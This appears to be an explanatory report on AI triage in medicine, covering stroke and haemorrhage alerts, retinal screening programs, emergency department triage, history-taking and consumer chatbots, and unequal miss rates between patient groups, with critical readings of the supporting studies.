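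In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested an alert at four stroke centres in the Houston area. A program made by Viz.ai analysed each scan within minutes. If it detected a blocked artery, it sent an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, who could view the images and message each other in the same app. The centres switched the alerts on one after another, on dates fixed in advance and mostly in random order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, helps separate the effect of the alerts from general improvement over time.

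Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment, the reduction was 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). Nearly all of the reduction came after the scan, when an alert could be expected to help. Unlike in LungIMPACT, faster notification led to faster treatment, because a team in the same hospital could start at once.

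It is less clear how much of this was due to the detection program. The alert came with image sharing and group messaging, and the doctors knew that colleagues could see when it had gone out. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy*, an analysis of a Dutch stroke registry, found that cloud-based image sharing was associated with an 8-minute reduction, and assessing patients directly in the procedure room with a 13-minute reduction. Changes like these might give a hospital much of the benefit without an algorithm.

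After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the alerts in use were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated before the alerts were introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was far too small to show whether the alerts helped more patients live independently. Based on the meta-analysis, saving 11 minutes should help about three patients in a hundred. Detecting a rise from 32% to 35% would take nearly 4,000 patients in each group.

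Deaths, however, fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop. This is too large to credit to the alerts. At 18 percentage points, it is about six times the share of patients who should benefit at all from an 11-minute gain, and most of those would be less disabled rather than saved from death. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they point out that fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death. The trial also counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, so any change in whom the doctors chose to treat would alter the death rate.

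Other studies have reported larger time savings. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes one in which time to thrombectomy fell by 15 minutes and transfers from smaller hospitals became 37 minutes faster after the same company's program was introduced. Transfers may well have more time to save, since two hospitals and an ambulance have to coordinate. But this was a before-and-after comparison, as was a more recent study by Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, which has a co-author at Viz.ai. These times tend to fall with or without a new program because stroke centres work constantly to cut them, partly because their accreditation depends on it.

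### Brain-haemorrhage alerts

Bleeding inside the skull is also urgent. About half of the deaths it causes occur within the first 24 hours, according to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*. How much an alert helps again depends on how long the scan would otherwise have waited to be read.

*Advanced machine learning in action* reports an early test of a program on 347 head scans that doctors had ordered as routine, the slowest queue, in early 2017. The program moved 94 of them into the urgent queue, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. The median wait was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for scans in the routine queue. Few alerts will save eight hours in an emergency department, where most head scans are already ordered as urgent.

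Results from busier and more urgent queues conflict. One academic hospital randomly switched off half of its haemorrhage flags. Reporting times averaged 73 minutes for flagged scans and 132 minutes for scans without a flag. The difference was statistically significant, but only by a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the expected direction. The program had detected bleeding in just 122 scans.

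A much larger study of 9,954 scans at another hospital found no improvement in speed or accuracy. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that the average turnaround for scans with bleeding was 147 minutes without the program and 150 minutes with it. Radiologists were already 99.5% accurate without the program, and their specificity was slightly lower with it, at 99.3% instead of 99.8%. That would mean seven false positives per thousand scans without bleeding, instead of two.

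The two hospitals' results may conflict because they displayed the flags differently. The first put its flags in the worklist, while the second showed them in a floating pop-up window, according to EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*. A pop-up changes the order of reading only if the radiologist stops to act on it. The length of the queue doesn't explain the conflict, because the waits without a flag were similar at both hospitals.

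Little evidence shows that faster haemorrhage reports change treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which report time fell from 67 minutes to 59 and length of stay from 471 minutes to 425 after prioritisation was introduced. An eight-minute cut in report time is unlikely to explain a 46-minute cut in length of stay, so something else had probably changed too. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* measured patient outcomes, but it too compared periods before and after an emergency department introduced its alerts. A randomised trial could answer the question by recording when patients with bleeding received treatment to lower their blood pressure, reverse blood thinners or relieve pressure on the brain.

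## Referral to specialists and emergency care

When a prediction determines who sees a specialist, or how soon a patient sees an emergency doctor, a mistake can mean that someone who is ill never sees a clinician, whereas every scan in a prioritised queue is eventually read. Patients can also ignore a correct result, and measures of the program's accuracy do not include this.

### Choosing a retinal program

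Early studies of retinal programs mainly tested whether they could read photographs accurately, and they largely could. After the US trial of IDx-DR in 2018, researchers tested a Google program in Thailand's national screening programme. It detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy and correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without it, according to the review *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*. Aravind Eye Hospitals and its partners had used Google's program to screen more than 600,000 patients in southern India by the time *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* was published.

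Health services now have to choose between AI products, but few studies compare them by name. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial programs on the same retinal photographs of 689 people from the screening programme in Kilimanjaro. The last two columns of the table below apply the results to 1,000 people, assuming 200 have referable disease (retinopathy advanced enough to need a specialist).

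| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 200 with the disease | Flagged, of 800 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios | 93.7% | 70.3% | 13 | 238 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 16 | 217 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 21 | 186 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 32 | 168 |

A service that chose Medios over Ophtai would find about 20 more people with the disease and refer 70 more without it. The table covers only a small part of the market. The researchers identified 26 systems, and some developers declined to take part or did not reply.

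Poor photographs explain many of the misses. When the researchers left out photographs that human graders could not grade, all four programs had sensitivities between 91.2% and 96.6%. Such photographs are far more common in some clinics than in others. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies. In three of them, an ungradable photograph was a reason for referral, and 29%, 35% and 58% of images were ungradable. The 58% came from a clinic in Thailand that used no pupil-widening drops for the first three months.

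If 300 of every 1,000 people had unusable photographs and the service referred them all, those referrals would outnumber the false alarms from any program in the table. Better cameras, eye drops and training for photographers might then save more appointments than a better program.

A program that needs an internet connection cannot give an immediate result when the connection fails. Medios runs offline as standard and SELENA+ can run offline, while the makers of the other two programs said only that they could potentially offer offline use.

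### Getting flagged patients to the eye clinic

In the Tanzanian trial, AI-supported screening raised the share of people with referable disease who attended within eight weeks from 18.2% to 35.9%. Those who attended after AI-supported screening did so an average of 10.9 days after being screened, compared with 36.9 days on the older route. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that the trial included 2,378 people at screening sites in 24 hospitals.

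The eight-week deadline may explain part of the increase. It ran from screening, so some patients on the older route had only a month left to attend once their results arrived. Attendance can keep rising for much longer than that. In a US study that Leigh and colleagues include, 32.6% of referred patients had attended after three months and 55.4% after a year. A longer follow-up in Tanzania might therefore show a smaller gap, although attending earlier still benefits people who need treatment.

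Face-to-face counselling may also have contributed to the increase. A trial in Rwanda, described in the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, came closer to isolating the effect of the delay. A program screened 827 people and flagged 275, whom the researchers randomised into two groups. One group got the program's result at once, and the other got referral advice three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second, a difference of about 15 people. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 to 2.61, so the result only just reached statistical significance. A delay of a few days probably does lose some patients, but this trial cannot show how many.

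In a US trial in young people with diabetes, 64% of the patients whom the program flagged saw a specialist (16 of 25), compared with 22% of those who received a routine referral without any screening (18 of 83). The two groups differed, however, because the flagged patients had just heard that a photograph showed signs of disease, which gave them a much stronger reason to go.

Across all six studies, Leigh and colleagues estimate that referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They report this as one additional completed referral for every four patients screened, but their percentages are shares of the patients referred, so the figure should be one for every four referrals. The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide for any one clinic. The largest gains came where few people had attended before.

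Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader in the clinic, or an ophthalmologist on a live video link, could also give an immediate result. The program's advantage is that it can do so where neither is available.

### Where 1,000 people end up

Using SELENA+'s accuracy and the attendance in the Tanzanian trial, the 200 people with referable disease fare as follows:

| Step | People with referable disease | Lost at this step |
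|---|---|---|
| Screened | 200 | – |
| Flagged by the program | 184 | 16 |
| Seen by a specialist within eight weeks | 72 | 112 |

The last row applies the 35.9% to all 200, because Cleland and colleagues planned to measure attendance among everyone with true referable disease. On the older route, 36 people would have reached a specialist.

Non-attendance therefore accounts for seven times as many missed patients as the program's errors. Replacing the least sensitive of the four programs with the most sensitive would flag about 20 more people with the disease, but at the same attendance rate only about eight of them would see a specialist within eight weeks. The new route brought in about 35 more people.

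The imbalance is even greater for the patients in most danger. About a quarter of the people with referable disease in the Kilimanjaro comparison had proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye and can bleed. That would be about 49 of the 200. Three of the programs found all 93 of these cases, and SELENA+ missed one. If these patients are no more likely than others to attend, about 31 of the 49 would not see a specialist within eight weeks, while the program would have missed at most one of the 49.

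People who don't need a specialist also take up appointments. If the 217 people flagged by mistake attended at the same rate as those flagged correctly, 85 of them would come, more than the 72 attendees with referable disease. Some of those 72 may then drop out before having laser treatment or injections. Cleland and colleagues made treatment uptake a secondary outcome of the trial, and it affects a patient's sight more directly than attendance does.

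Some patients miss follow-up appointments even when a study's results depend on their attendance. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, 37 of 220 patients never had the follow-up examination at an ophthalmology practice. A service should therefore budget for reminders, transport and repeat calls as well as the software. If a program already flags nine in ten of the people who need treatment, calling patients who miss appointments may well prevent more blindness than improving the algorithm.

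### Triage in the emergency department

Emergency departments sorted patients long before they used algorithms. In the United States, a nurse usually gives each new arrival a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go first, those at level 3 often wait longest, and those at levels 4 and 5 can go to a fast-track area for minor problems. Nurses often choose the wrong level, and *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates between 14.5% and 33%.

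Taylor and colleagues studied a program for this task in *NEJM AI* in 2025, using 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same deployment, explain how it works. The program uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities:

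- that the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital
- that the patient will need emergency surgery
- that the hospital will admit the patient.

If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language. The nurse then assigns the level used to route the patient, which may differ from the program's.

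These were the results for the 180 days before and after each department introduced the program:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 min | 292 min |

Nurses also became better at spotting patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report that quotes the study. They did this while giving fewer patients an urgent level, which suggests they were sorting patients better, unless the mix of patients had changed. Patients reached their first care area sooner, and the sickest moved on to critical care over two hours sooner.

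The study recorded whether nurses agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who agreed often generally did better than the program alone, while those who agreed less often did worse. The program may have improved the first group's decisions, or those nurses may have been better at their jobs and known when it was right. Either way, the nurses who often disagreed would have done better, on average, by accepting every recommendation.

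A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the program. The first department introduced the program in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, so at both, the earlier period fell mostly in winter and the later one mostly in summer. The first department's earlier period also included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. After adjusting for known differences between the periods, the researchers attributed a reduction of 15.6 minutes, or 5% of the median stay, to the program. Unmeasured differences could still account for some of that reduction.

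The number of visits also rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the capacity freed by shorter stays. But stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more patients, so some of the growth probably had another cause, which might also have changed the mix of patients. The economic analysis has eight authors, four of whom, including Levin, work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

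It is also unclear whether a department needs software to get the benefit. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona used machine learning on nearly 50,000 past visits to predict which patients would need a bed, then reduced the result to a decision tree that staff can follow without a computer. HospiMedica's *Simple Triage Protocol Reduces Emergency Department Length of Stay* reports that the average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, in a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients. That is close to the 5% in Taylor and colleagues' study, although the departments and study designs differed. Much of the gain in both studies may come from sending more patients to areas where they don't need a bed.

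Safety is harder to judge than speed, because the study did not follow patients after they left the department and cannot show whether staff sent any of them home too soon. In the second period, nurses put 32,300 patients at levels 4 and 5, about 10,500 more than they would have at the earlier rate. If one in 200 of these additional patients had a serious illness, about 50 people would have been in the wrong queue.

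Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of new triage methods and found no proof that AI programs improve patients' outcomes. In four studies of adults, the programs distinguished patients who became critically ill from others with a pooled AUC of 0.874. The reviewers project that such programs could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses in every 10,000 visits, while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. Accepting three or four false alarms for each critical illness caught would be worthwhile in most departments, but the projection assumes that staff act on the program's output.

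A better test would show nurses the recommendation only on randomly chosen shifts and follow every patient for a month, including those who went home. Kaiser Permanente is building a triage program for 21 emergency departments in northern California, which is enough for such a trial. According to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, the team will measure how quickly critically ill patients get care, how well the program identifies fast-track patients, and how long all patients stay.

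### Chatbots that take the history

A language model can question a patient before a consultation and give the doctor a summary. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China, where many people see a specialist without a referral. Their chatbot, PreA, used a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

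Patients answered PreA's questions about their symptoms and medical history by typing or speaking on a phone. PreA then produced a report with suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses, listing evidence for and against each. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. Specialists in the control group got a report with only the patient's age and sex.

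| Average time per patient | With PreA | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's conversation with the chatbot | 3.5 min | – |
| Specialist's reading of the report | 0.25 min | 0.07 min |
| Consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |

Consultations were 29% shorter. Counting the time spent reading the report, the specialist saved 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%. Patients spent longer giving information overall (6.6 minutes instead of 4.4), but less of that time was with a doctor. They still rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44). They knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings.

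Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues who did not take part. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who agree to try a new tool may already work faster.

The trial provides less evidence about whether the diagnoses were right. Expert reviewers rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the diagnoses in the specialists' notes. But the comparison left out cases where PreA and the specialist disagreed and included cases where the specialist had written nothing. It also measured the quality of the notes, which can be poor even when a doctor with three minutes per patient makes the correct diagnosis.

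PreA's diagnosis matched the specialist's note in two-thirds of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the specialists had read PreA's suggestion first and may have anchored on it. Tao and colleagues looked for signs of anchoring by training a classifier to identify notes from patients who had used PreA, and it did little better than chance. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the classifier could not detect a doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion, since the resulting note would look like any other. The suggestions evidently mattered to the doctors, because 63 of the 111 named them among PreA's most valuable features.

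The choice of training data also affected performance. Before the trial, the researchers fine-tuned a second version on recordings of 515 local consultations and tested both versions on 300 simulated patients. The second version reproduced the habits of hurried clinics, failing to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and a needed test in 39%. The researchers did not use it in the trial.

### Chatbots that advise patients directly

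Every patient in the PreA trial went on to see a specialist, so the chatbot informed doctors but did not decide which patients they saw. By contrast, a consumer chatbot's advice can determine whether a person seeks care at all, and no clinician sees the conversation.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on written cases with varied details. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the test produced 960 responses across 21 areas of medicine. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but under-triaged early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

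The chatbot was also more likely to recommend less urgent care when the case description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). An effect of that size would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to 57%. This is a worrying weakness in a tool for the public, because people who are unsure whether to seek help often play down their symptoms.

The 52% depends on the mix of cases in the test, so it does not estimate the share of real emergencies the chatbot misses. A test with more strokes and fewer cases of early respiratory failure would have produced a lower figure. iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies* reports that OpenAI also objected that the test did not reflect typical use, in which people add details over several messages. The objection is reasonable because a good follow-up question can uncover the symptom that makes a case urgent. But a person who plays down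 a symptom at first may keep doing so, so only a test with full conversations can show whether the chatbot misses fewer emergencies in typical use.

Evidence from real patients is scarcer and comes from simpler tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four suitable studies, all of programs that follow fixed rules. None tested a language model or other machine learning. Meanwhile, general practices in England received 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, about three times as many as two years earlier, though not all the systems that handle them use AI.

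Under-triage in the four studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, largely because the studies defined it differently. In a Finnish study of 877 patients, the tool's advice was less urgent than a nurse's in 151 cases. The researchers still classed 97.6% of the advice as safe, because only 21 patients whom the nurse considered urgent were told they did not need prompt care. A review of those 21 cases found no harm. In a Canadian study, the tool recognised all ten emergencies among primary care patients, but a tool that misses one emergency in five would catch ten in a row about 11% of the time.

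Even correct advice helps only if the patient follows it. In a US study of a COVID-19 tool, 53% of the people it directed to emergency care did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or sought help elsewhere, but the result resembles the eye clinic's, where most people who needed a specialist did not attend in time.

### When the algorithm does not flag a patient

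The same miss has very different consequences in these settings, depending on who sees the patient next and when:

| Setting | Who sees the patient next | Next chance to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | No specialist | The next screening, ideally a year later |
| Emergency triage | The nurse who assigns the level, then a clinician | Immediately, or within hours |
| Chatbot report before a consultation | The specialist | Within minutes |
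| Consumer chatbot | Possibly nobody | Whenever the patient seeks help |

The harm from a missed referral depends on how quickly the disease progresses relative to this interval. Retinopathy usually progresses over years, so a patient with moderate disease may come to little harm if she returns for the next screening. But she may not return, and a program that missed the disease once is more likely than average to miss it in the same eye again. A year is far too long to wait with proliferative disease, so the programs' near-perfect detection of it matters more than their overall sensitivity.

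In the emergency department, the nurse can see the patient and override a low score because of signs the program never receives, such as grey skin or laboured breathing. This protection depends on nurses continuing to look for those signs. A patient at level 4 still sees a clinician, but in an area designed for quick treatment, where staff may not expect serious illness. Checking vital signs again before discharge would give staff another chance to detect it.

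The danger of a report like PreA's is that it may leave out something important. If a patient mentions chest pain and the summary omits it, a specialist who relies on the summary to save time may not ask about it. The patient can still bring it up again during the consultation, if the shorter visit leaves enough time.

A consumer chatbot offers none of these safeguards, although respiratory failure can kill within hours. When it advises someone to stay at home, it should therefore also state which changes would make the situation urgent and how soon to seek help if nothing improves. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) recommends such "safety-netting" text for triage in general practice. The text gives patients a way to catch wrong advice, but it works least well for people who are confused, alone or inclined to play down their symptoms. A health service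 that offers a chatbot can also have a nurse call back a sample of the people the chatbot advised to stay at home, starting with those whose symptoms could fit an emergency.

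## Which patients are missed, and who is responsible

An algorithm can miss disease more often in one group of patients than in another. This matters most in rule-out, where nobody examines the patients the algorithm clears.

### Fairness of the final decision

Computer scientists usually test an algorithm for fairness by comparing its errors between groups. Grote and Keeling describe three such tests: equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, and equal positive predictive values (predictive parity). When prevalence differs between the groups, no algorithm can pass all three unless its predictions are perfect.

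Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both groups, so it passes the first two tests. Prevalence is 20% in one group and 5% in the other. For every 1,000 people screened in each group, the results are these:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people missed | 20 of 200 | 5 of 50 |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
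| Cleared people who have the disease | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |

The program fails the third test, and the people it clears in the first group have more than four times the risk of those it clears in the second. A clinic that refers everyone whose risk exceeds 2% would still want to examine the patients cleared in the first group.

Grote and Keeling argue that all three tests, when applied to the algorithm alone, assess the wrong thing. A patient has a complaint about fairness only if the final decision is unfair, because that decision is what affects them. A clinician may correct a biased score or, through their own bias, make an unfair decision from a fair one.

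Grote and Keeling take their example from knee osteoarthritis. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad on the standard grading scale, which researchers developed decades ago in a white British population. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm on X-rays from a more diverse group to predict the pain patients reported, and it accounted for much more of the racial difference in pain than the standard scale did. In Grote and Keeling's hypothetical case, such an algorithm is right for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients, and a clinician's accuracy rates for the two groups are reversed.

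Grote and Keeling put accuracy at 80% for both groups if the clinician and the algorithm average their judgements. Settling every disagreement with a coin toss would give the same result, so averaging could do better if the more confident of the two is usually right. If the algorithm diagnoses the Black patients and the clinician diagnoses the white patients, accuracy is 90% for both groups. Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement because they consider it degrading to send only the disadvantaged group to a machine, and because the clinician would have no reason to confront their own bias.

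Grote and Keeling prefer to divide the cases by confidence. The clinician and the algorithm both assess every X-ray, and a clinician who is unsure defers to the algorithm if its confidence is high. Accuracy would again be about 90% if the clinician is less confident about the patients they tend to get wrong. That condition is hard to meet when the clinician's errors come from false beliefs about those patients. Grote and Keeling would therefore also have clinicians diagnose some Black patients themselves, under supervision, and learn from a heat map of the areas that were important to the algorithm's assessment.

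### Equal results from unequal misses

The calculation below extends Grote and Keeling's two-group example to rule-out triage, a case they do not calculate. In rule-out triage, the clinician sees only the patients whom the algorithm refers. The calculation treats the example's accuracy figures as sensitivities and assumes that the clinician and the algorithm make their errors independently.

| Of 100 patients with the disease | Black patients | White patients |
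|---|---|---|
| Algorithm does not refer them | 10 | 30 |
| Clinician examines them but misses the disease | 27 | 7 |
| Clinician finds the disease | 63 | 63 |

Sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for Black patients and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for white patients. The final decisions are equally sensitive for both groups, but they miss more cases than either judge would alone, since even the weaker judge finds 70% in each group. Without the assumption of independence, sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, so triage never finds more cases than the weaker judge. Assuming independence again, if either judge could flag a patient, as in some versions of the peer model, they would together find 97% of cases in both groups, though with more false alarms.

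Equal final decisions are therefore not enough to justify an arrangement. If the service had enough clinicians to examine everyone, this one would fail Grote and Keeling's division of labour standard, which also depends on patients' total welfare.

The equality would also disappear if training removed the clinician's bias and raised their sensitivity for Black patients to 90%. The service would then find disease in 81 of 100 Black patients but still in only 63 of 100 white patients. Even a perfect clinician would find only 70 of the white patients, because the other 30 are never referred. A clinician can correct a biased score only in patients who are referred, by noticing something the algorithm did not take into account or by discounting a false alarm.

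Real readers also miss patients at the second step. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a program read mammograms before human readers did. The human readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the program had correctly flagged. A service that wants to reduce unequal misses therefore has to count the misses at each step for each group, because a better threshold won't help patients when clinicians dismiss correct flags.

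### Evidence on unequal misses

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained programs on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, and measured how often the programs labelled ill patients as having "no finding". In the collection with the most detailed records, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

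The programs were also less likely to give these groups false alarms, which suggests they were biased towards calling these patients healthy. If the images had only been harder to read, both kinds of error should have been more common. The bias may have come from the "correct" answers, which were diagnoses that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and those reports may already have been biased in the same way. In one of the three collections, however, men and people over 80 fared worst.

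Two tests of fairness also conflicted in this study. Ill young patients were more likely to be missed than ill older patients, but young patients whom the program cleared were less likely to be ill than older patients it cleared, because fewer young patients are ill to begin with. A service could equalise the miss rates by setting a different threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that such thresholds are unreliable for small groups, that the number of thresholds multiplies as categories are combined, and that equality sometimes requires worse results for one group.

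Newer training methods have not removed the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a program trained on X-rays paired with their reports, without separate disease labels. It detected disease about as well as three radiologists did, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did, especially between Black women and white men. The comparison used only 666 X-rays, few of them from Black women, so the size of that gap is uncertain. On a much larger Spanish collection, the program's miss rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

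Results are more encouraging for commercial programs built for a particular screening service. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight such programs on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The patients were mainly South Asian, White and Black. The programs were intended to rule out disease, so that human graders would see only the images a program had flagged. They detected 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative retinopathy, with little variation by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation.

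Differences were larger for milder retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina. Sensitivity for these cases ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% across the programs and varied more between groups. False alarm rates differed most. Among people with no retinopathy, one program flagged 4.3% and another 61.4%, and rates differed by up to 44 percentage points between groups screened by the same program. These errors take up graders' time but don't leave disease undetected. If a flag sent patients straight to a hospital, some groups would make many more unnecessary trips than others.

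The human graders were also more accurate for some patients than for others. In records from north-east and south-east London, the first grader correctly referred 99.4% of cases of active proliferative retinopathy in people under 30, but 91.7% of those in people aged 75 or over. A program should be compared with these figures rather than with perfect equality, which the human graders didn't achieve.

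In breast screening, Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between Google's program and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Two groups failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity, but both were small. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the program's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would contain about 20 cancers, so the difference is probably one woman's cancer. Among the most deprived tenth of women, the program's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

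Even a study of 115,973 women therefore can't show whether the program is safe for its smallest groups. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200,000 visits to compare the detection of proliferative retinopathy across just three ethnic groups. A single hospital will never have enough cases for such a comparison, so hospitals that use the same program should pool their missed cases.

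Skin cancer programs show a clearer gap in accuracy between patient groups. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), which combined 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter than on darker skin. Accuracy also fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photographs, where a triage program would be most useful.

A screening rule can be unequal even without an algorithm. England's eye screening programme now invites people every two years instead of every year if their last two screenings found no retinopathy. *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity* (2025) simulated this rule on past records and found that it left people of some ethnicities at higher risk of a late diagnosis. People with the same screening history evidently had different future risks. A service would not detect this if it checked only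 whether its program reads photographs equally well for all ethnic groups.

### When people respond differently to the same score

Bias can also enter after the prediction. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 members of the public to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial if released. Some participants saw an algorithm's risk score and others did not. For each defendant, Green and Chen measured the score's influence as

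(average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it).

An influence of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score for Black defendants. A score that treated both groups identically would still have led to unequal decisions.

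The most confident participants tended to perform worse. If clinicians are similar, dividing cases by confidence would not produce the 90% accuracy that Grote and Keeling expect. But the participants were lay people judging defendants, and doctors may behave differently.

The closest medical experiment found no such effect. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman using the same script. After physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

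The advice helped both groups about equally, so it left the original gap almost unchanged. With one case and 25 physicians per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in how physicians used the advice. Still, the result shows why a hospital should compare final decisions between groups as well as how much the advice improved them.

### The charge of solutionism

Grote and Keeling consider whether their own proposal is an example of "solutionism", Evgeny Morozov's term for treating a social problem as if a technical fix could solve it. Health inequalities have social, economic and psychological causes, and a better reading of a knee X-ray does nothing about most of them. It might even harm Black patients. If their extra pain comes from stress or physically harder jobs, an algorithm that leads to more knee surgery will expose them to operations after which the pain is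 likely to return.

They reply that these inequalities have persisted for decades, so it would be wrong to ignore a tool that might reduce them. But they say a service should use one only if there is evidence that it suits its purpose and that nothing simpler, such as a better grading scale, would do. The service must also watch for gradual changes in how staff use the tool, and judge its effects on care as a whole, including trust between patients and clinicians. The people most affected should help plan its use. There must also be good evidence that the tool works in practice, ideally from trials combined with observation of clinics.

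Much of the objection still stands after this reply, because few programs in current use could meet all five conditions. The knee algorithm could not, because nobody has established what causes the difference in pain. The conditions are still useful for triage, especially the one about gradual change. A hospital might buy a program to reorder its queue, then have one radiologist read the unflagged scans instead of two, and later have nobody read them. Each step would save money and look small, but the last would remove the only person who could correct the program's bias.

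### Who answers for a case that nobody read

When a radiologist misses a cancer, colleagues can look at the image and judge whether a competent reader should have seen it. They have no one's reading to judge if a program cleared the image without a human looking at it. The manufacturer should answer for a program that performs worse than promised, but a program sold with a sensitivity of 95% performs as promised if it misses one cancer in 20.

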